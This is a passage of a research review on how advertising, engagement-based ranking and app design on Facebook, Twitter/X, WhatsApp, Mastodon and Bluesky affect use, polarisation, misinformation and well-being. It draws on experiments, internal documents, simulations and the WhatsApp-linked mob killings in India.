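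Advertising did at least as well as a subscription on every measure. Profits were slightly higher with advertising, though the difference was within the margin of error. Users also gained more from the service, mainly because a fee drove many of them away while advertisements drove away few. The company benefited from advertising mainly because it could charge advertisers different prices for reaching different people. When users could choose between the two, about 17 per cent subscribed, and total profits, time spent and benefits to users barely changed.

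The comparison depends heavily on the 0.05 figure. If people would pay more than 5% of what they would demand to leave Facebook, a subscription would bring in more money and lose fewer users at any given price. The simulation also holds the quality of the content constant, so it compares two ways of funding the same feed. Three of the four researchers had earlier written the model in which advertising makes harmful content profitable, and they say the new result leaves that effect out.

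### Meta's ad-free subscription in Europe

Meta already offers Europeans a choice of this kind, for legal reasons. In 2019, the German competition authority prohibited the company from combining people's data from different sources without their consent. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms, later built on that decision. Meta needed valid consent to keep using personal data for advertising, and it argued that people consent freely if they can pay to avoid the advertisements. In *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023), Meta cited a July 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court in support and said it still believed in "an ad-supported internet".

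The subscription initially cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 through a phone app, where Apple and Google take a share. In November 2024, Meta cut these prices to €5.99 and €7.99, with a further charge for each additional account. It also added a free version with "less personalized ads", which uses only a person's age, location and gender, how they respond to advertisements, and what they look at during the current session. Some of its advertisements interrupt the user and can't be skipped for a few seconds.

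The European Commission ruled in April 2025 that Meta's original choice between paying and full personalisation broke the Digital Markets Act, because it lacked an equivalent option that used less data. It fined Meta €200 million, and Meta has appealed. *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, a critical commentary by Barczentewicz, explains the reasoning that a company that gives some people a service free cannot charge others for refusing to let it combine their data. Meta introduced new choice screens in January 2026. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, objects that users must still decide whether to pay before they see the less personalised option, and that interruptions make this option needlessly worse. Britain does not require such an option, and Meta announced a subscription there at £2.99 on the web and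 £3.99 on phones, according to The Current.

This dispute concerns data and consent. Meta did not design the subscription to reduce compulsive use, and there is no published evidence that subscribers get a different ranking system, fewer notifications or a feed that ends. Meta's own account suggests that they don't. In its annual report on compliance with the Digital Markets Act, Meta (2026) states that the absence of advertising is "the only difference that end users will experience", and that it still personalises everything else in the feed. Only adults can subscribe, so the subscription does nothing for the teenagers at the centre of the debate about harm.

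No public figure shows how many people subscribe, and the 17 per cent in the simulation is a prediction for a sample of Americans. The European Commission said in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) that it would seek evidence on the effect and uptake of the new choice. The nine-year experiment gives one reason to expect few subscribers. If the median user values Facebook at most about $3 a month more without advertisements, €5.99 is a poor bargain except for people who especially dislike advertisements or want to keep their data out of advertising.

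No one has published a study of how subscribing changes the time people spend on Facebook or how they feel. A fair test would offer the subscription free to a random group and compare them over time with people who were not offered it.

### Seeing advertisements and depending on them

Even that study would measure only the effect of seeing advertisements, while Zuboff and Wu object to what a company builds because it depends on advertising. Someone who sees no advertisements may still be using a feed that the company built around selling advertising.

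In the extension study, Facebook still supplied advertisements to people who never saw them, so it had the same reason to keep them scrolling. In the nine-year experiment, Facebook gave up nearly all the advertising revenue from the ad-free group. But that group was only 0.5 per cent of users, far too small to affect what Facebook's engineers chose to build. The experiment changed only whether advertisements appeared in the feed.

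Meta earns nothing directly from the extra time a European subscriber spends on Facebook, but it still benefits from keeping subscribers active, because their posts and comments give other people something to look at between advertisements. Advertising brings in more than 97 per cent of Meta's revenue, so a team deciding whether to release a feature has little financial reason to consider what would suit subscribers. The law may also discourage Meta from building a separate product for them. The Digital Markets Act requires the version that uses less data to be equivalent to the main one, and Meta argues that keeping the rest of the feed personalised avoids making the paid version worse. A calmer feed might suit some subscribers better, but Meta would have to persuade regulators that it was equivalent.

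The extension study contains some indirect evidence about the incentive. About two-thirds of the variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users. People with more friends than the median saw fewer advertisements, as did those the researchers predicted would be most put off by them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues expect this pattern from a company that wants to keep people active, particularly those whose presence keeps others there. The evidence is correlational and concerns the number of advertisements rather than the choice of posts, but it suggests that Facebook weighs the revenue from another advertisement against the attention it might lose.

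Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their result applies to one person losing advertisements while everyone else keeps them. If nobody saw advertisements, the posts on Facebook could change, and so could the products people buy and the prices they pay. They expect some of these changes to hurt consumers, citing evidence that product prices and market concentration rose when digital advertising became less effective in the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite for prices, and an experiment on 0.5 per cent of users can't settle the disagreement.

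To test the incentive itself, Meta would have to fund Facebook by subscription across a whole country or a similarly large group of connected users. It would also have to let the engineers responsible for that group judge changes by whether people kept subscribing, and give them enough time to rebuild the ranking system and notifications. Researchers could then compare the resulting product and its users' health with Facebook and its users elsewhere. Meta has published no such test.

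## Feeds ranked by engagement and feeds ranked otherwise

Researchers can change an optimisation target more easily than a revenue model. They can use a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of a few hundred volunteers while the social media company keeps selling advertising. Facebook has also changed its optimisation target without changing how it earns money.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

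In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his product managers a new goal. Until then they had worked on showing each user relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being, and told users he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

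Facebook measured its progress with a points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. According to KEYT, respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction.

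Suppose a photograph of a new puppy gets 100 likes and five significant comments, while a post insulting one side in a local dispute gets ten likes and 40 significant comments. A like earns one point and a significant comment earns 30, whether it is angry or kind, so before any multipliers the photograph scores 250 points and the insulting post scores 1,210.

Facebook mostly got the business results it wanted. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but many of those surveyed by data scientists that summer thought their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers also reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured.

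Publishers and politicians adapted to the formula. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, which gave it a reason to blame the algorithm. The Polish team's account is more persuasive because the team was admitting that its own posts had become more negative, although it could also have been using the algorithm as an excuse. Nobody had a comparison group of parties unaffected by the change.

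Facebook's data scientists proposed several corrections. One was to reduce "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the system predicted people would comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. Reducing it for civic and health content cut the spread of false posts in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other content. In her memo of a meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

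In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It later corrected this by cutting the angry face's value to zero, and engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about press coverage of the documents.

Demoting individual posts sometimes failed because their scores were so high. The average post scored a few hundred points, though *How Facebook Fills the Feed* explains that a score could reach a billion or more. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but half a billion points still put the post at the top of the feed (Nieman Lab, 2021).

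The 2018 change shows that a company funded by advertising will sometimes accept less viewing time if it expects more people to keep coming back. But the change replaced one measure of engagement with another, so it can't show what happens when a company stops ranking by engagement.

### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under almost any ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study designed to isolate the effect of the ranking itself. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and at the same time the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants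 then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The tweets that Twitter's system picked expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the system's picks, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but slightly happier too, so the ranking seems to have selected for strong emotion in general as well as anger.

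Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The complaint that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want therefore holds for politics on Twitter, but not for the feed as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so letting people choose their own feed may make it more comfortable for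 them but no fairer.

When readers welcomed two tweets equally, the researchers picked the one without hostility. This small adjustment greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. But the researchers had readers' actual answers about every tweet, while a platform has to predict nearly all of them, with the poor accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues described.

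### Chronological feeds and political attitudes

Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet. To look for more lasting effects, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election and measured political attitudes at points between two weeks and three months after the start. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Other experiments with Meta reduced reshares or showed people less from like-minded sources. These also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though Facebook's own staff had blamed reshares for much of the trouble after 2018.

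Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching off a ranking system might not undo its earlier effects. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76 per cent were using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could separately test the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

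Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Neither switch changed party loyalty, polarisation or well-being.

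Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the ranking changed which accounts people followed. Users who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. By the end, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. A long-standing user's chronological feed therefore partly reflects years of earlier ranking. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users. Age, education and other recorded characteristics did not account for the contrast, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

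This is fairly indirect evidence about engagement as a target. Posts in X's ranked feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, but the system also favoured conservative posts over liberal ones, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one. A change in someone's opinion of the Trump investigations is also different from lost sleep or anxiety, and whether it counts as harm depends partly on one's politics.

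### Hiding toxic posts

If toxic posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce use. Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested this with 742 people who installed a desktop browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension first recorded two weeks of ordinary use. For the next six weeks, it stopped a randomly chosen group from seeing posts and comments that software predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. This removed about 7 per cent of what the group would have seen.

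Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7 per cent. Time on Twitter did not clearly change, although people opened it less often. Users received 27 per cent fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter, because they looked at less of the feed. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on sites the extension did not alter, mainly social networks such as Reddit. Their own posts became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter, which would benefit other users.

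Any interference with a carefully tuned feed might make it less engaging, whatever the posts contained, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to check this. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing by doing so. The results on whether people disliked the experience were mixed. There was weak evidence that participants wanted more money to read further hateful posts. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and some people found it entertaining.

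In the same research group's economic model, harmful content keeps people on a service longer and leaves them worse off. The experiment supports the first claim, but a later one casts doubt on the second, at least for toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and tracked anxiety and depression in 664 users with standard questionnaires. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points.

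Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people with the toxicity filter. Some people in the comparison group had a similar number of harmless posts hidden at random, and their mental health did not change, so gaps in the feed are an unlikely cause. The harm was greater for people whose feeds came mostly from ordinary users rather than large accounts, and there was almost none among heavy Reddit users, who mainly follow topics. Unpleasant posts can still carry news of people the user knows, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the filter cut people off from arguments among their friends and political allies.

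The result is surprising enough to need repeating in a larger sample. It also conflicts with earlier experiments in which people felt somewhat better after leaving Facebook. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a feed with less toxic content is better for the person reading it.

### Five other rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger browser-extension experiment, tested rankings that promote some posts instead of only hiding others. 9,386 American adults installed an extension that could alter their desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else received one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

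Two of the five rankings reordered existing posts to favour "bridging" qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. The "challenging stereotypes" ranking replaced political posts with ones that went against expectations, such as a conservative taking a liberal position. The "diverse approval" ranking replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last ranking added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

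| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Bridging up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

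The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes a day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Average desktop use was about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and under 2 on Reddit, so some of the small changes in minutes are sizeable relative to average use. Moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced time on Facebook by about 7 per cent but increased it on X by 16 per cent. The researchers don't know why the two platforms differed.

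Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from roughly 40. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the rankings added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, political knowledge or support for political violence. About half the participants completed a follow-up survey, and the completion rate was similar in every group.

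### Reactions to a post and attitudes months later

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Milli and colleagues report an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, based on how much tweets in a chronological feed differ from one another. Stray and colleagues measured how much people differ, and people's feelings about political parties are long-held and slow to change. Tweets can make a reader briefly angrier at the other side several times a day without changing that reader's answers to a later survey.

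The experiments also differed in what they used instead of engagement ranking. A chronological feed removes the platform's selection but doesn't favour calm or accurate posts, and it rewards accounts that post often. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results, gives the difference in alternatives as the most likely reason the Challenge found an effect on polarisation when the experiments with Meta did not. The Meta experiments took something away or showed people more from the other side, whereas the Challenge looked for posts that might appeal to both sides. The Challenge's result is not isolated, since an earlier ten-day experiment on X narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points by moving hostile political posts down the feed.

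The findings on mental health are harder to reconcile. The Challenge ranking that moved toxic posts down had no effect on well-being, while the filter that hid them made anxiety and depression worse. The filter may have cut people off from friends whose posts it hid, whereas people could still scroll to posts that had been moved down. The teams also used different questionnaires, and the well-being survey, which asked how often people felt cheerful, calm and rested, may have missed some of the symptoms that the other team measured.

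None of the experiments could reproduce what happened after Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, when parties and publishers rewrote their posts to suit it. A browser extension used by a few thousand volunteers gives politicians no reason to become more civil. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people would adapt what they post. That is plausible, but parties and publishers adapted to the 2018 formula in a way its designers had not intended.

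### What a different target costs the company

Some safer rankings have not reduced use, which suggests that advertising does not force companies to rank as they do. Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding posts for angry-face reactions. In one of the experiments with Meta, showing people less from like-minded sources did not change how long they spent on Facebook. On X, four of the five Challenge rankings increased average use, two of them clearly. A platform's existing ranking is what its engineers have managed to build so far, and it may not be the most profitable one available.

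Short tests are one reason companies miss such improvements. Cunningham and colleagues' examples, such as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, suggest that a better feed can take months to increase watch time or retention. A company that relies on a two-week test can therefore give people a worse feed and lose some of them, a mistake it could correct without giving up advertising. Some people at Facebook understood this danger. In a training video about the 2018 change, an employee said, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But comments and reshares were also quick measures of behaviour, and they rose for bad reasons as well as good ones.

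Giving users time to adjust does not make every safer ranking profitable. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Their experiment ran for longer than that, and three of the five alternatives still reduced time on Facebook by 7 or 8 per cent on average. Two of those three were the only alternatives that clearly reduced polarisation. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks also reduced use, but that is too short a period to know whether use would have recovered.

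The loss of advertising could be serious. If Facebook showed 27 per cent fewer advertisements, it would have to charge 37 per cent more for each one to earn the same amount. Jiménez Durán and colleagues doubt that advertisers would pay much extra for a cleaner feed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about appearing beside offensive posts, and the price of a thousand advertisements fell from $1.75 to $0.68, before reaching $2.23 by 2024. Users also shift some of their time to rivals, as they did when they moved to Reddit, so a company that is alone in cleaning up its feed loses more than it would if its competitors had to do the same.

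Advertising therefore limits which targets a company will choose, but leaves it some choice. Facebook did not use all of that freedom in 2020, when it declined to extend a promising fix if that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI), the measure that had helped cause the problem. In August 2021, while still earning nearly all its money from advertising, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Users had told the company in surveys that they wanted less politics, and it had faced criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits.

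## WhatsApp and other networks without advertising

In 2018, WhatsApp had no advertisements and showed each chat's messages in the order they arrived. About 200 million people used the app in India, and The Brazilian Report put the number in Brazil at 120 million. False rumours still spread widely in both countries, and in India mobs killed people over some of them.

### Forwarding, large groups and encryption

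Anyone who received a video on WhatsApp could forward it with a few taps. The copy carried no link to the person who made it, and it usually arrived from a friend, a relative or another member of a group. Groups could hold up to 256 people. Most were private, but public groups connected strangers because anyone with an invitation link could join. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 76 per cent of Brazilian users belonged to groups, and 58 per cent to groups that included people they didn't know.

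If someone forwards a video to five full groups of 256 members, with no other members in common, it reaches 5 × 255 = 1,275 other people. If one in a hundred of them forwards it to five new groups of the same size, the next round reaches about 16,000 more. Real groups overlap and many are small, so these figures are far too high for a typical message, but they show how a rumour can spread widely without a ranking system to promote it.

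WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipients can read a message. This protects private conversations but prevents the company from finding and removing false messages. Facebook could at least lower the score of a harmful post, but WhatsApp did not score messages.

In Brazil, the cost of mobile data made rumours harder to check. Many people had unlimited use of social media and messaging apps but little access to the rest of the internet, according to FactorDaily's *WhatsApp skewed Brazilian election, proving social media’s danger to democracy*. Melo and colleagues report that a fact-checking agency examined the 61 most-shared images in Brazilian political groups and found only 10 per cent true. These were activist groups, so the figure is weak evidence about family chats, and nobody knows how many votes the images changed.

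### The mob killings in India

In June 2018, a video of a man on a motorbike snatching a child from a street spread across India, with messages warning that kidnappers were active in Bangalore. The clip came from a child-safety film made in Pakistan, but someone had cut the ending, in which the man returns the child and holds up a sign about how quickly a kidnapping can happen in Karachi. Mobs killed an estimated ten people after the clip circulated, according to the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*.

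The BBC searched more than 30 million English-language news articles and checked each case against other outlets. It confirmed 31 deaths in 23 incidents over two years. Twenty of the incidents happened between April and July 2018. Data journalists at IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks since January 2017, in a tally published by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet. IndiaSpend found only one earlier attack of this kind, in 2012, and no evidence in any case that the victims had abducted children. Both counts depend on press coverage, which probably grew as the killings became national news, so they may exaggerate how suddenly the violence rose.

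These reports establish that the rumours were false, that they spread on WhatsApp and that some attackers acted on them. They don't show how many victims would have lived if WhatsApp had not existed. Rumours also spread by word of mouth, and nearly everyone who received the video did not attack anyone.

In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji, Bhat and colleagues studied why people in India passed on messages linked to mob violence. They interviewed experts and held discussion groups with users in four Indian states in 2018 and 2019, funded by a WhatsApp research award. They concluded that people had overestimated the role of technology and underestimated the role of politicians, television news and local conditions. Many lynchings were unrelated to kidnapping rumours. Mobs attacked Muslims and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, over alleged cow slaughter. People who shared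 messages against these groups did so mostly out of prejudice rather than ignorance.

The kidnapping rumours depended less on ideology. People shared them because they distrusted strangers, trusted whoever had sent the message or thought they had a duty to warn others. WhatsApp seems more important in these cases, because it carried the same warning to many towns through people the recipients trusted. Jency Jacob, who runs BOOM, said in an article republished by the Centre for Internet & Society that outside the cities, such videos were often people's first experience of the internet, and they didn't always check them.

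The Indian government had its own reasons to blame WhatsApp. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasted ministers' anger at the app over kidnapping rumours with their silence about killings in the name of protecting cows.

### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp responded by changing the app's design. In mid-2018, it began labelling forwarded messages. That July it also limited forwarding to five chats at a time in India and 20 elsewhere, and in January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide. On 7 April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, it limited the forwarding of "highly forwarded" messages to one chat at a time. Udayavani's *Whatsapp sees 70 percent drop in viral forwards after imposing limit* (2020) defines these as messages already forwarded more than five times.

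According to Gadgets 360, the limit of five had reduced forwarding by 25 per cent worldwide. Within three weeks of the April 2020 change, WhatsApp reported a 70 per cent fall in the number of highly forwarded messages. WhatsApp had not changed its revenue model and had no ranking system to adjust, so the fall is good evidence that a design feature can affect how far messages spread. The size of the effect is less certain, because forwarding had jumped at the start of the pandemic and might have fallen back anyway, and users could also copy a message and paste it into other chats. WhatsApp did not report how much of the fall was in false messages, which encryption would have made hard to discover.

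Melo and colleagues had modelled the earlier forwarding limits using data from public political groups in India, Brazil and Indonesia. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. In the model, one person shares a rumour with some of their groups, exposing everyone in them. Each exposed person then has a fixed chance of sharing it. The researchers compared limits of five, 20 and 256 groups.

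The lower limits made a rumour spread about ten times more slowly, or up to a hundred times more slowly in the researchers' conclusion, which compares a limit of five with one of 256. But a sufficiently catchy rumour still reached nearly everyone. When the researchers used the actual gaps between posts in the Indian groups, a rumour reached 60 per cent of users within 200 minutes despite the limit of five. Those groups had a lot of automated posting, which probably made the spread look faster than it would be among ordinary users.

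A delay can still be useful. About 80 per cent of the images in the data circulated for two days or less, so a slowed rumour may die out before it reaches most people. The delay also gives the police longer to respond. Melo and colleagues did not model the one-chat rule of 2020, which should slow a rumour further.

### Paying people to see less

Researchers have also run randomised experiments to test how seeing fewer of these messages affects people. Rumours on WhatsApp travel mainly as videos, images and audio, so Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, paid some users in Brazil to turn off automatic media downloads and not open any media for the three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. More than 700 people took part. Afterwards, the researchers asked them which of four true and four false headlines they had already seen and which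 they believed.

Participants who had avoided media recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer of the false rumours. They also recalled fewer true stories, but that drop was smaller. On average they became no better at telling true from false, though people who usually received political content several times a day got better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse. Participants' political polarisation and well-being did not change.

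The team repeated the experiment in 2024, before national elections in India and South Africa and local elections in Brazil, and 2,220 people completed it. Some avoided media on WhatsApp for four weeks. Others limited their total use of WhatsApp each day. The abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the limit as ten minutes, but the slides by Ventura and Tucker (2025), *Deactivation Experiments*, give it as five. Participants saw less misinformation and less uncivil political argument, but also less news. Their political attitudes and their ability to identify false stories did not change.

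This time, participants reported being happier and less anxious, especially if they spent more time on offline activities. The larger sample and the limit on total use may explain why the result differs from the 2022 one. People who accept money to use their phones less may also expect to feel better, and the researchers could not hide which group they were in. Even so, the result suggests that heavy use of a service can harm its users even when the service has no advertisements and does not rank content.

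Short experiments like these could easily miss the damage a rumour does. A kidnapping rumour can leave the average user's beliefs unchanged and still lead a few people to kill someone. The experiments also measured the effect of taking messages away. VoxDev's *How does social media influence democracy?* describes a study of political WhatsApp groups during the 2021 state election in Tamil Nadu, India. The study found that the groups could improve voters' knowledge but might also polarise their political preferences.

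### A simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small simulated social network to find out which problems would appear without a company trying to hold users' attention. Its 500 users were programs that used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to decide what to do. Each had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey, including age, religion, interests and political party. At each of 10,000 steps, the simulation picked one user, which could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The researchers ran the simulation five times.

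The network had no advertisements, but it had a simple form of engagement ranking. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts, chosen with a preference for posts with many reposts. Larooij and Törnberg describe the network as free of engagement optimisation, but this is true only of the version in which they replaced the five popular posts with recent ones.

Three familiar problems appeared in the basic network. About 92 per cent of follows were between users in the same political camp. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

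Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes.

| Change | Following across parties | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent posts instead of popular ones | No improvement | Fell sharply | Increased |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | No clear change | Fell somewhat | No clear change |
| More posts from the other side | Little change | Little change | Little change |
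| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | Rose slightly | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden user biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, showing recent posts instead of popular ones cut the largest following from about 203 users to 56, so popularity ranking was responsible for much of the inequality in follower numbers. But users still followed others on their own political side, which suggests that political separation did not depend on the ranking. Larooij and Törnberg blame a feedback loop in which users repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through the reposts, and those accounts gain followers.

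The simulation is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The researchers got similar basic results with two other language models, but all such models learn from text that includes a lot about partisan behaviour online, so an agent told that it is a committed Republican may act out a stereotype. Hiding biographies did not reduce the separation, so agents weren't relying only on labels, though they could still recognise an opponent from a post. The finding that chronological order helps partisan users also seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' study of real Twitter feeds, where the chronological tweets were less partisan than the ranked ones. But that study measured what people saw, while the simulation measured who gained followers.

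More recent work gives limited support to the method. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real Twitter posts to 13,835 agents and added news to some of their feeds. The agents engaged more with news, as people had in a comparable experiment, and the effect was similar in size after adjusting for how much news each study had added. But moving two news posts from random positions to near the top of a 40-post feed raised news from 8 to 41 per cent of the agents' actions. People also favour the top of a feed, but an increase that large may partly reflect how language models process a long prompt. Li and colleagues did not test whether agents form networks as people do, a condition on which Larooij and Törnberg's explanation depends.

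### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon and Bluesky are social networks without advertising. Mastodon consists of independently run servers, many of them moderated by volunteers, and its feeds are chronological except for an optional one for exploring. Bluesky's default feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, but users can choose other feeds.

Many people left Twitter for Mastodon after Musk's takeover, which let researchers compare the same people's posts on both networks. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) scored the posts with software and found that 4 per cent of the average user's tweets were toxic, compared with 2 per cent of their Mastodon posts. Because the users were the same, the gap doesn't reflect differences between people, but it could reflect differences in topic. They discussed politics and entertainment on Twitter, and mostly Mastodon and the move on Mastodon.

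*Fediverse Sharing* (2025) compared Mastodon with Threads, a Meta network that ranks its main feed, and found more toxicity on Mastodon, though average scores were very low on both. The paper suggests that Mastodon's lack of central moderation explains the difference, whereas *Analyzing Toxic Behavior and Its Impact on the Mastodon Community* (2026) credits moderation by individual servers for keeping toxicity low. Neither paper tested the effect of moderation separately.

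*Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Iran war, Bluesky users spread their attention across nearly all the events of the crisis. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of a single engagement-based feed. It attributes the detached, ironic tone of the popular posts largely to Bluesky's early users, many of them academics, journalists and people on the left. Chronological networks may well be calmer, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of the feed from the effect of the people who chose it.

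### Facebook's ownership of WhatsApp

Although WhatsApp carried no advertisements in 2018, it had belonged since 2014 to Facebook, an advertising company. A large messaging service was valuable to Facebook even without advertisements, because it kept people from moving to a rival and could earn money later. Easy forwarding and large groups helped the service grow, so Facebook's business could have influenced WhatsApp's design. WhatsApp accepted some loss of activity when it limited forwarding, but only after the killings and pressure from the Indian government.

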